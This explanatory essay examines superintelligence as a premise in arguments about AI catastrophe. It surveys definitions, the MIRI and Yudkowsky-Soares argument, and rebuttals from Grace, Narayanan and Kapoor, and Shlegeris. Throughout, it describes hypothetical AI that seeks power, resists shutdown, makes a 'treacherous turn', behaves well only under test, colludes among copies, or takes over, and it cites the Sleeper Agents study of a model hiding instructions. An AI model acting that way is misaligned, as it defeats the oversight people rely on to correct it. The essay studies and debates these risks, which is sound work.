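# Superintelligence as a premise in arguments about AI risk

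## What does "superintelligence" mean, and which claims about it are in dispute?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe take such a system as their starting point. Some companies now explicitly aim to build superintelligence, including Meta and Alibaba, according to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026).

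Researchers disagree about how seriously to take superintelligence. People who hold the superintelligence view think it is a realistic prospect that should shape what people do about AI now. The best-known alternative, the normal technology view, comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They expect the effects on society to be slow even if AI's capabilities improve quickly, so the disagreement is about more than the speed of AI progress.

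### The idea from 1965 to 2014

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

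In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used the word "Singularity" for the point at which existing models of human affairs stop working, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would ever produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years of dog time might never arrive at a single human insight.

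Dated forecasts in this tradition have a poor record. Good's deadline has passed, though Vinge's has not. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) identifies an earlier case in the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A missed date is evidence about the forecaster's method, but it is little evidence about whether the thing forecast can exist.

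In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much wider public. It defines a mind as superintelligent if it far outperforms humans at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest", in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes. This definition covers digital computers, networks and biological brains, whether or not they are conscious.

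### One word, several thresholds

Writers on AI often treat "superintelligence", "ultraintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any cognitive task a human can) as synonyms, although the terms set very different thresholds of capability. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes a good deal of confusion to this habit.

Bostrom compares the machine with individuals, so it has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best negotiator at negotiation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, uses a finer scale that grades a machine's performance within one class of problems as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (nothing could do better). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every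 cognitive domain. He includes the "optimal" grade because humans can already perform some tasks perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child.

Yudkowsky adds a condition about plans. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence whose goals correspond to a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, will follow plan π₀. If a human can think of another plan, π₁, with a higher expected score (E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀]), the prediction is probably wrong, because the machine would have found π₁ too, or something better. This condition is weaker than omnipotence. The machine may be unable to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun, and it may fail to achieve its goals. But a machine that people defeat because it overlooked a move they could see is not a superintelligence in this sense.

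A more demanding definition compares the machine with humanity as a whole, or at least with very large groups. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, while Bostrom's definition requires it only to outperform each expert individually. The difference could be large because most human know-how is spread across many people. For example, no individual could build a jet engine from memory.

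"Strong AGI" is a lower threshold than superintelligence. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI passes human level within a few years. Their essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as top humans in virtually everything. It describes such systems as "humans in the cloud". They need not think anything a gifted person couldn't, although they would work faster and cost less. The term is unrelated to the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", which, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

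Would an AI count as superintelligent if it were better than every living mathematician at proving theorems but could not run a laboratory? Such an AI could not notice that a reagent has gone off, decide which of six failing experiments to drop, or learn these things on the job as a new doctoral student would.

A system that is far better than any mathematician at mathematics but cannot learn laboratory science is a superintelligence in mathematics. Bostrom allows for such "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outdo humans in one field and are useless outside it. The system does not meet his main definition, since laboratory science is plainly among the "domains of interest". It is not strong AGI either, because it cannot learn laboratory work. Even in mathematics, its status is uncertain if it is compared with the whole profession, including its seminars, libraries and software,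 rather than with each mathematician individually. If it could learn laboratory work, and every other kind of thinking work, about as well as the best people do, it would be strong AGI. It would still not be a superintelligence, because outside mathematics it would only match the best humans. Two people could agree on every fact about the same machine and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

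Forecasts differ by decades depending on the threshold chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The study also found that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

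Another difficulty is that Bostrom's definition does not specify whether the humans being compared with a superintelligence may use machines. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI, so they call superintelligence, as most people conceive it, incoherent.

### Four claims that people run together

People who say "superintelligence is a serious risk" are usually making four separate claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it will come soon, that the takeoff will be fast, and that it would be able to overpower humanity.

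The argument that superintelligence is possible is that human brains are physical objects, evolution did not design them for science, and nothing obvious marks their level as the highest attainable. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. These arguments do not establish how much better machines could become. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes AI that only modestly exceeds human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks, a stage that might last years or decades. Someone can believe in that stage and still doubt that godlike AI would follow.

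Whether superintelligence will come soon depends on the present state of the technology. According to the joint essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Those dates were two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario in April 2025. Many other researchers accept that machines will one day surpass people but doubt that current methods can achieve this. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. He argues that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, lack a working model of the physical world and that human-level AI needs a different design.

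Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days, weeks or months, and a gradual one takes many years. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, shows that a takeoff can look abrupt to the people living through it even if progress has not sped up, depending on how intelligence is measured. If an average human scores 100 on an imaginary scale and Einstein scores 200, computers that gain two points a year need fifty years to get from one to the other. But the two men's brains are nearly identical, and on an evolutionary scale that starts with flatworms, the average human might score 98 and Einstein 100. At two points a year, computers would then need only one year.

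Most arguments for a fast takeoff assume that AI progress will speed up. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. If each round is quicker or achieves more than the last, capability growth accelerates, and the result is Good's intelligence explosion. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT, expects a continuous takeoff, which he has defined as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People call this the "slow takeoff" view, but it would still be the fastest economic change in history, since the world economy takes twenty years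 or more to double at ordinary growth rates.

The claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity depends on how a system's capability, meaning what it can do at a task, relates to its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI may be able to design a superb weapon but have no factory to build it in. Those who accept the claim think that enough capability reliably turns into power. Those who reject it think that people can withhold the access, money and authority an AI would need to turn its capability into power.

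An AI that could overpower humanity would also not necessarily do so. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to achieve this. Amadori and colleagues describe two groups of experts who agree that superintelligence is near and would be overwhelmingly powerful, but disagree about alignment. One group expects the operators to stay in control, so that the first country or company to build the system could dominate all the others. The other expects humanity to lose control, with extinction the most likely result. These are two different threat models, which are specific accounts of who or what would cause harm, by what steps, and with what result. In the first, a government uses an obedient AI to do harm, and better alignment would only make the AI more dependable for that purpose.

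A person can accept some of the four claims and reject others, but the claims are not fully independent. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to ask when it will come. A fast takeoff would also make human control easier to overthrow, since governments and rival developers would have less time to respond.

### Who holds what

The table compares five positions on these claims. It lists Yudkowsky with Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

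| | Possible? | Soon? | Fast takeoff? | Able to overpower humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Perhaps; they decline to name a year | Likely, though their case does not require it | Yes, and almost certain to do so if developers use anything like present methods |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Yes | More likely than not by about 2035 | Yes, once AI automates AI research | Yes; they expect controls other than alignment to fail |
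| Christiano | Yes | A serious possibility | Continuous, but quick by any historical standard | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition | No | No | Not if people limit the power that AI systems hold |
| Doubters of current methods, such as LeCun | Mostly yes, in principle | No, not without new ideas | Mostly doubtful | Divided; LeCun thinks not |

The first three rows are similar, but the people in them disagree widely about the odds. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a public list of estimates of the chance that humanity dies out after losing control of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky puts it above 95%, Christiano at 50% and LeCun at zero.

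The last two rows both answer "no" to "soon", but for very different reasons. LeCun doubts the technology, so a sufficiently impressive new system ought to weaken his doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In a September 2025 guide for readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Their case rests on diffusion, the gradual adoption of a technology by people and organisations, including the changes they make to use it well. Factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), a report on companies pursuing self-improving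 AI, similarly cautioned that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life.

Fisher and Severini conclude that such disputes depend mostly on beliefs about history and technological change, and much less on technical knowledge. Their conclusion fits the argument over diffusion well, but it fits the question of whether AI can take over AI research less well, because developers can measure that in their own laboratories.

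Both camps would interpret the arrival of strong AGI in the same way. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the joint essay that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their own framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect that to happen, because they think a system can acquire such abilities only through long real-world experience, which it can't gain faster than the world allows.

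## Why do arguments about AI catastrophe start from superintelligence?

The best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the claims that an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity and that people would have no chance to correct their mistake. Both claims are much easier to defend if the AI is a superintelligence. But anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or far off can then dismiss the whole argument, so it matters how much of it holds without that premise.

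### The argument step by step

Bostrom set out most parts of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Two works from 2025 combined them for the general public: *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at MIRI. The three versions differ in emphasis, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

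1. Someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. The system pursues goals. It keeps steering the world towards some outcome and works around obstacles.
3. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. More resources and more control would help it reach almost any goal, and so would stopping people from switching it off. It therefore has a reason to take power from people.
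5. People cannot check its work well enough to notice the danger in time.
6. If it moves against humanity, it wins.
7. Nobody gets a second attempt, because the first failure kills or permanently disempowers the people who would have learned from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Bostrom was more tentative in 2014.

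The claim about pursuing goals does not require the AI to have desires or feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way but keeps playing to win. On this account, any system that can finish long, complicated tasks despite surprises must persist in much the same way.

One reason to expect a superintelligence to have the wrong goals is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A machine would therefore not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. MIRI adds that developers do not write goals into a modern AI but train it by rewarding good behaviour, and they cannot yet inspect the result to see which goals the training produced. By analogy, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and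 fat, which was a good guide to nutrition only until people invented junk food.

Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and moves against people only once it can win. To illustrate how powerful a superintelligence could be, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, so that they do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI treats this as the minimum a superintelligence could do, but accepts that slow experiments would limit such a nation's progress.

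### Taking the premise out

Suppose AI reaches strong AGI, matching top humans at virtually everything, but goes no further. Suppose also, for now, that only a handful of these systems turn against people.

The claim that the AI pursues goals still holds without superintelligence, since companies want AI that can finish long projects whether or not it is superhuman. The claim that its goals may be wrong also holds, and some of the evidence for it comes from models well below human level. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study of January 2024, in which a model with secret instructions kept them hidden during tests and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators.

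An AI that falls short of superintelligence has a weaker reason to take power, because it is less likely to succeed. Let p be the chance that a takeover works, and let V, F and W be how well the AI's goal does after a successful takeover, after a failed one, and with no attempt. A takeover is worth trying only if pV + (1 − p)F > W. For a superintelligence, p is close to 1, so a takeover is worth trying whenever V is greater than W. If p is 1% and F is zero, V has to be more than 100 times W. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about her own life ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or something comparably bad). Ruling the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort or resources, but it is so difficult and resource-intensive that it is never a sensible step towards that goal.

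The claim that people could not check the AI's work is also weaker if the AI is no more capable than human experts. Today's main training methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and MIRI argues that these methods stop working once people can't understand the answers. Experts can usually follow other experts' work, given time. But they would struggle to keep up if the AI wrote faster than they could read, and auditors often miss fraud by people no cleverer than themselves.

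The claim that the AI would win fails if AI systems are only as able as the best humans. A handful of them would face eight billion people who already hold the weapons, money and positions of power. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it.

Without the premise of superintelligence, the claim that people would get no second chance mostly fails. If a human-level AI tries to seize power and loses, people survive, learn what went wrong and retrain or scrap the system. The exceptions are single acts of enormous harm, such as releasing an engineered pathogen, which would not require a superintelligence.

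### Reasons for assuming it

The simplest reason for assuming superintelligence is that developers say they are trying to build it. MIRI quotes OpenAI's July 2023 announcement that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI and that current alignment techniques would not scale to one. OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem and disbanded it ten months later. The developers' stated aim is good evidence of where money and effort are going but weak evidence that they will succeed, and ambitious aims help companies raise money. A contributor to the discussion in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offered a better argument: superintelligence is more likely than usual to arrive in a decade that has already had startling progress and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. That supports taking the premise seriously but not treating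 it as given.

Another reason comes from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and it ought to cover the worst conditions the system will meet. One of the contributors to MIRI's essay used similar reasoning to defend a moratorium on AI development as the kind of measure to choose when nobody knows what will happen, because it helps in the largest number of possible futures. But engineers design a bridge for a specified maximum load. If the load had no upper limit, no bridge would be safe enough, and the only safe course would be to build nothing. MIRI gives that answer for superintelligence, and it may be right, but it offers little help in deciding which weaker systems are safe. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) warns that a moratorium could lead to secret development without safety rules, and to a faster and less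 careful race once it ends.

The argument from chess is that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence even though nobody has met one. A beginner who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. In chess, the Elo rating system gives this confidence a precise basis. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, so a lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 99%.

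The formula works because both players start with equal pieces, under rules that neither can change, and because earlier games have measured their strength at chess. If the weaker player starts with enough extra pieces, the prediction reverses. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the pieces. MIRI replies that the real world offers far more possible moves than chess does, and so more ways for the better player to win. That is plausible for tasks such as finding flaws in software, but less plausible for tasks where better thinking soon stops helping. Grace gives the example of weather, which is so chaotic that even a very capable AI probably could not forecast it much further ahead than people can.

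Even a much better player can have a strange weakness. Commenters under MIRI's essay discussed how researchers at FAR AI, a safety organisation, used another AI to find a way to beat KataGo, the leading Go program. One of the essay's contributors answered that people who need an AI's help to find the trick have not shown that the program is less than superhuman, and another commenter noted that KataGo's developers soon fixed that weakness. However, people will have tools in any real conflict. So the analogy supports the claim that if an AI is better at the whole contest, including the resources and tools on each side, it will probably win, but it does not establish that being better at thinking is enough.

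The last reason is that safety methods tested on weak systems may fail on strong ones. This has the most force of the four because it concerns what people can learn in advance, and it led to the sharpest exchange under MIRI's essay. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, argued that gradual progress would let developers practise on weaker AIs. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the situation to a city raising a dragon. However much experience the citizens have with the harmless baby, their methods must work the first time on an adult that can burn down the city. This is still true if they raise the dragon over a decade, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

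Shlegeris accepted that the step exists but denied that the story shows people would probably fail at it. Things often work in new conditions, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He asked which comes first, AIs that plot against people or AIs that could beat them. If plotting appears much earlier, developers can study it and test remedies on systems too weak to do much harm. If it appears much later, they will have very capable AIs that are not plotting and can help make the next ones safe. The danger is greatest if the two appear at about the same time, and Shlegeris saw no strong argument that they will.

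Yudkowsky replied with an example in which two dozen things change between the AIs that cannot take over and the AIs that can. Developers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. If those surprises cause one-third of the developers' solutions to fail, he argued, everyone dies. Another commenter objected that the remaining two-thirds should be plenty if the solutions back each other up.

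The chance of safety depends heavily on whether every safeguard must hold or one is enough. Suppose there are six safeguards and each has an independent two-thirds chance of holding. The chance of safety is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, if all six must hold, and 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9%, if any one is enough. Real safeguards would fall between these extremes, and they are unlikely to be independent, since a clever enough AI might defeat several in the same way.

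A further comment gave a better reason than the dragon for expecting tests to mislead. A satellite might have one set of software for testing and another for launch, with engineers allowed to run only the first on the ground. An AI that can tell whether an opportunity to seize power is real is similar, because it can behave well in every test and differently afterwards. An AI could do this without being superintelligent, as long as it already had goals worth hiding and could recognise a test. Shlegeris agreed that hidden hostility is the main thing to fear, and said his aim was to be confident that AIs are not hostile before they become powerful.

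Discounting what people learn from weaker systems makes the argument for catastrophe harder to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the case for doom cannot be tested. If good behaviour by today's models can never count against the theory, bad behaviour should not count for it either. Shlegeris's question at least has observable answers, since researchers can look for plotting in each new generation of models.

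### Does the premise assume its conclusion?

If "superintelligence" means an AI that can beat humanity at anything, then by definition it can beat humanity in a war, and the argument has established nothing. MIRI's definition is open to this objection because it describes an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A commenter recast the dispute as a short dialogue in which one side fears whatever system can take over the world, and the other replies that this is a tautology and rules out in advance any study of how the danger comes about.

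Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it mentions only cognitive performance. Under that definition, the claim "a superintelligence would win" could be false, and it needs a separate argument that thinking ability leads to power. A reader can test any version of the case by replacing the word "superintelligence" with a list of the tasks the system can do and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

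In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence relies on general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. The argument is valid only if both premises use the same sense, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is then false, because a generally intelligent machine might reconsider a monstrous goal and a merely instrumental one might not be able to outmatch people at everything.

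The natural reply is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Bostrom says that by intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine with enough of that skill could think about its goals, understand that people find them appalling, and still keep them, because changing them would be a loss by the standard of its present goals. MIRI has answered similar complaints by saying that the debate hardly changes if people stop using phrases like "general intelligence" and talk directly about solving many kinds of problem.

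This reply keeps the argument valid, but the argument's defenders must then show that skill at matching means to ends is enough to overpower a civilisation. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and deny only that superintelligence would be the reason.

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025) describes another error, which is to replace what is known about a thing with a vaguer description and then draw a conclusion from that description. For example, Bob is a vet, vets can prescribe medicines, and people who can prescribe medicines can probably prescribe Ozempic, so Bob probably can. The reasoning fails because the last step ignores the fact that Bob is a vet. Similarly, someone might describe an AI as goal-directed and conclude that it will gather resources because goal-directed things generally do,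 ignoring the years developers spent training it to be useful to people. An argument about goal-directed systems in general therefore cannot settle what trained ones will do, although the objection does not show that training works.

### Grace's gaps

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, condensed the basic case for AI risk into three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control of the future. She then listed where each claim needs more support than it usually gets.

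Grace distinguishes a system that tends to bring about an outcome from one that takes every opportunity to do so. A machine built from a huge number of "if X, then do Y" rules could keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to tidy it or acquiring resources to pay for the work. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means, so the market may favour the less ambitious kind of machine. Since 2022, companies have moved somewhat towards the more ambitious kind. MIRI points out that leading developers now deliberately train models to pursue objectives, and that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was more tenacious than earlier models. Grace left open how far the market would push developers towards such systems, and the question remains open.

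Grace questions whether AI systems' goals would be bad by comparing learning values with learning faces. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of human values could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would also ruin a face, but image generators trained on many faces do not leave out noses. She suggests that a system that learns human values from a lot of data may get them only slightly wrong, much as one decent person's values differ slightly from another's. She also doubts that AI systems will have goals about the distant future, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead and have little reason to build machines that do.

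The comparison works well for an AI's knowledge but less well for its goals because, as MIRI stresses, a model can describe human values perfectly without acting on them. Grace concedes that an AI that only pretends to share the values in its training could have almost any goal.

Grace questions whether superintelligence would give an AI control, because she doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to knowledge and institutions that many people built up over time. An AI twice as clever as any human would get a larger share of what society already sells, rather than technology twice as good. It might not get even that if the law does not let it own anything and its earnings go to the company that runs it. The cleverest people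 also don't run the world, and Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

Such comparisons among humans cover a narrow range of ability, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside that range. They are much better evidence about AI that only slightly exceeds human ability, which is what Grace means by "superhuman".

Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that do not match humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to cause human extinction. A reply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* points out that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along with something monstrous. Employees' interests also conflict, and large conspiracies leak, whereas an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. This is a good reply,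 but it relies on features missing from the three-claim version of the argument, which was Grace's point. She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Would many human-level copies be enough?

If human power comes from many people working together, an AI might match it through numbers too. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022). He presented it as an alternative for readers who find superintelligence hard to believe.

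Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same amount of computation could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That workforce would be comparable in size to the population of the United States. Karnofsky argued that if these copies had human-like skills and wanted to disempower humanity, they would pose a civilisation-scale problem, whether or not any of them was a genius.

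The number depends heavily on its assumptions. If training takes a thousandth as much computing, the same calculation gives about 300,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than a rival civilisation. But developers can also buy more computers after training, so the number of copies could grow beyond the first year's figure.

Much of the argument still holds without superintelligence if there are enough AI systems. A very large population of AI workers could plausibly win a conflict, especially once people depended on it to run factories and networks. People would struggle to check its work because there would be so much of it, and they would be unlikely to get a second attempt after a successful takeover. But they could still understand any single piece of the work, and the population would have to grow large before it became dangerous, which would give them time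 to notice.

The copies would also have to act together. In the comments under MIRI's essay, the writer Roko Mijic argued that advanced AIs would form thousands of competing firms, each with a reason to report a rival that tried to seize power. One reply was that the AIs might be copies of only a few models. Human employees want different things, but two copies of a model whose only goal is that paperclips get made would have exactly the same goal, whichever copy makes them. This is a reason to expect copies to cooperate more than people do, if the copies have long-term goals at all.

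Grace thinks that assessing the risk would require measuring how much thinking AI systems do in total, what share of it serves their own goals rather than their users', and what share of that goes into gaining power. She thinks AIs with a combined ability slightly above von Neumann's could not take over the world, while AIs equal to a million modern civilisations probably could. Karnofsky's estimate is relevant to the total but provides little information about the shares.

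Several hundred million tireless experts could themselves be called a superintelligence, since Bostrom's 2014 book allows for "collective superintelligence", in which many lesser minds together vastly outperform anything that exists now. But Karnofsky's version needs no individual mind better than a human one, so doubts about whether such a mind is possible do not affect it. Even in the fictional example in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI, Sable, becomes superintelligent only late in the story, after it has escaped and gathered resources while running as many copies.

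### The dispute over restating the case

Some people who fear an AI takeover want the public argument to rely less on a sudden leap to superintelligence. The dispute under MIRI's essay began when Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood, objected to the claim that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. He said this was false for chess, Go, essay writing and much else. Another participant noted that chess programs could compete with human players by the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. The participant conceded that the claim was hyperbole and suggested saying that people usually cannot compete "within just a handful of years".

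Shlegeris thought the correction complicated the argument a good deal. If AIs about as capable as humans exist for several years before superintelligence, everyone will be able to see during that time that AI matters. Researchers will be able to study misaligned systems that are too weak to take over, and use human-level AIs for safety research and defence. He thought three years of this would make a takeover about a third as likely.

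One of the essay's contributors was unpersuaded, saying that the intended readers were not mainly concerned with whether takeoff is fast or gradual, and that most of the essay's points probably held either way. Shlegeris compared this to warning Americans of an invasion on the east coast when it might equally come on the west coast. Even if the remedy is the same, he said, the description makes the warning harder to assess. Greenblatt said he would have been less critical if the essay had concluded only that AI seems extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain.

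Greenblatt also estimated how much human-level AIs could contribute. He imagined well-aligned AIs doing three million person-years of work a year, equivalent to 60,000 workers at fifty times human speed. If a fifth of them worked on alignment, in two months they would produce the equivalent of about eight years of research by more than 10,000 top experts. The contributor objected that starting with aligned AIs begs the question. Greenblatt replied that aligning roughly human-level systems may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and he put the chance of such systems secretly plotting at close to 50%.

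A sceptical commenter called Sinclair complained of a bait and switch. When Sinclair asked why anyone should worry if current methods will not cause an intelligence explosion, people replied that there were still other problems, then listed ones that society could handle in the normal way. When asked what would help, Sinclair wanted an argument that AI could cause extinction without an intelligence explosion. Sinclair said it would matter whether language models or some new kind of AI came out ahead, and how good AI became at new science, including weapons.

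The exchange produced no agreed restatement, but it does show that a case for near-certain extinction needs the premise and a case for serious danger does not. Anyone arguing that extinction is more than 90% likely has to explain why years of work alongside human-level AI would not help much, and the easiest explanation is that superintelligence arrives quickly. Shlegeris, who rejects the leap, still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book's near-certainty, wrote in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow AI development will be extremely valuable.

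## Can machines far surpass people who use machines?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise itself. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they doubt that AI alone could far outdo people who use AI. In April 2025 they made two predictions on this basis, one about forecasting and one about persuasion. By December 2026 AI systems had matched a team of top human forecasters but had not clearly surpassed it. In mathematics, which the predictions did not cover, AI had solved problems that no mathematician had managed to solve.

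### Why they call the idea incoherent or impossible

Narayanan and Kapoor say that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how people define it. They think the popular picture, which ranks animals, people and future machines on one scale of intelligence, is incoherent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a way to measure it on a single scale.

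This criticism of the picture is fair, but it does not affect Bostrom's definition, which compares performance field by field and needs no single number for a machine's overall ability. The charge of impossibility is therefore more important.

One reason to doubt that machines can far surpass people who use machines is that human ability comes mostly from tools and learning. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said people today would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past because of what they have learned and the tools they use. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. On this view, the contest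 that matters is between people with AI and AI acting alone, and Narayanan thinks people can make sure they win it. He calls this future "co-superintelligence".

They allow for some exceptions. Machines far outperform people at chess because chess rewards very fast calculation, and a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But they think speed matters much less in most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

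People who use an AI can always copy its answer, so they should never do worse than the AI alone, provided they have time and know when to defer. But someone who only passes on a chess program's moves adds nothing to its play. A more informative measure is how much better the AI does with a person's help than without it. If it does no better with help, people can match the AI only by copying its answers.

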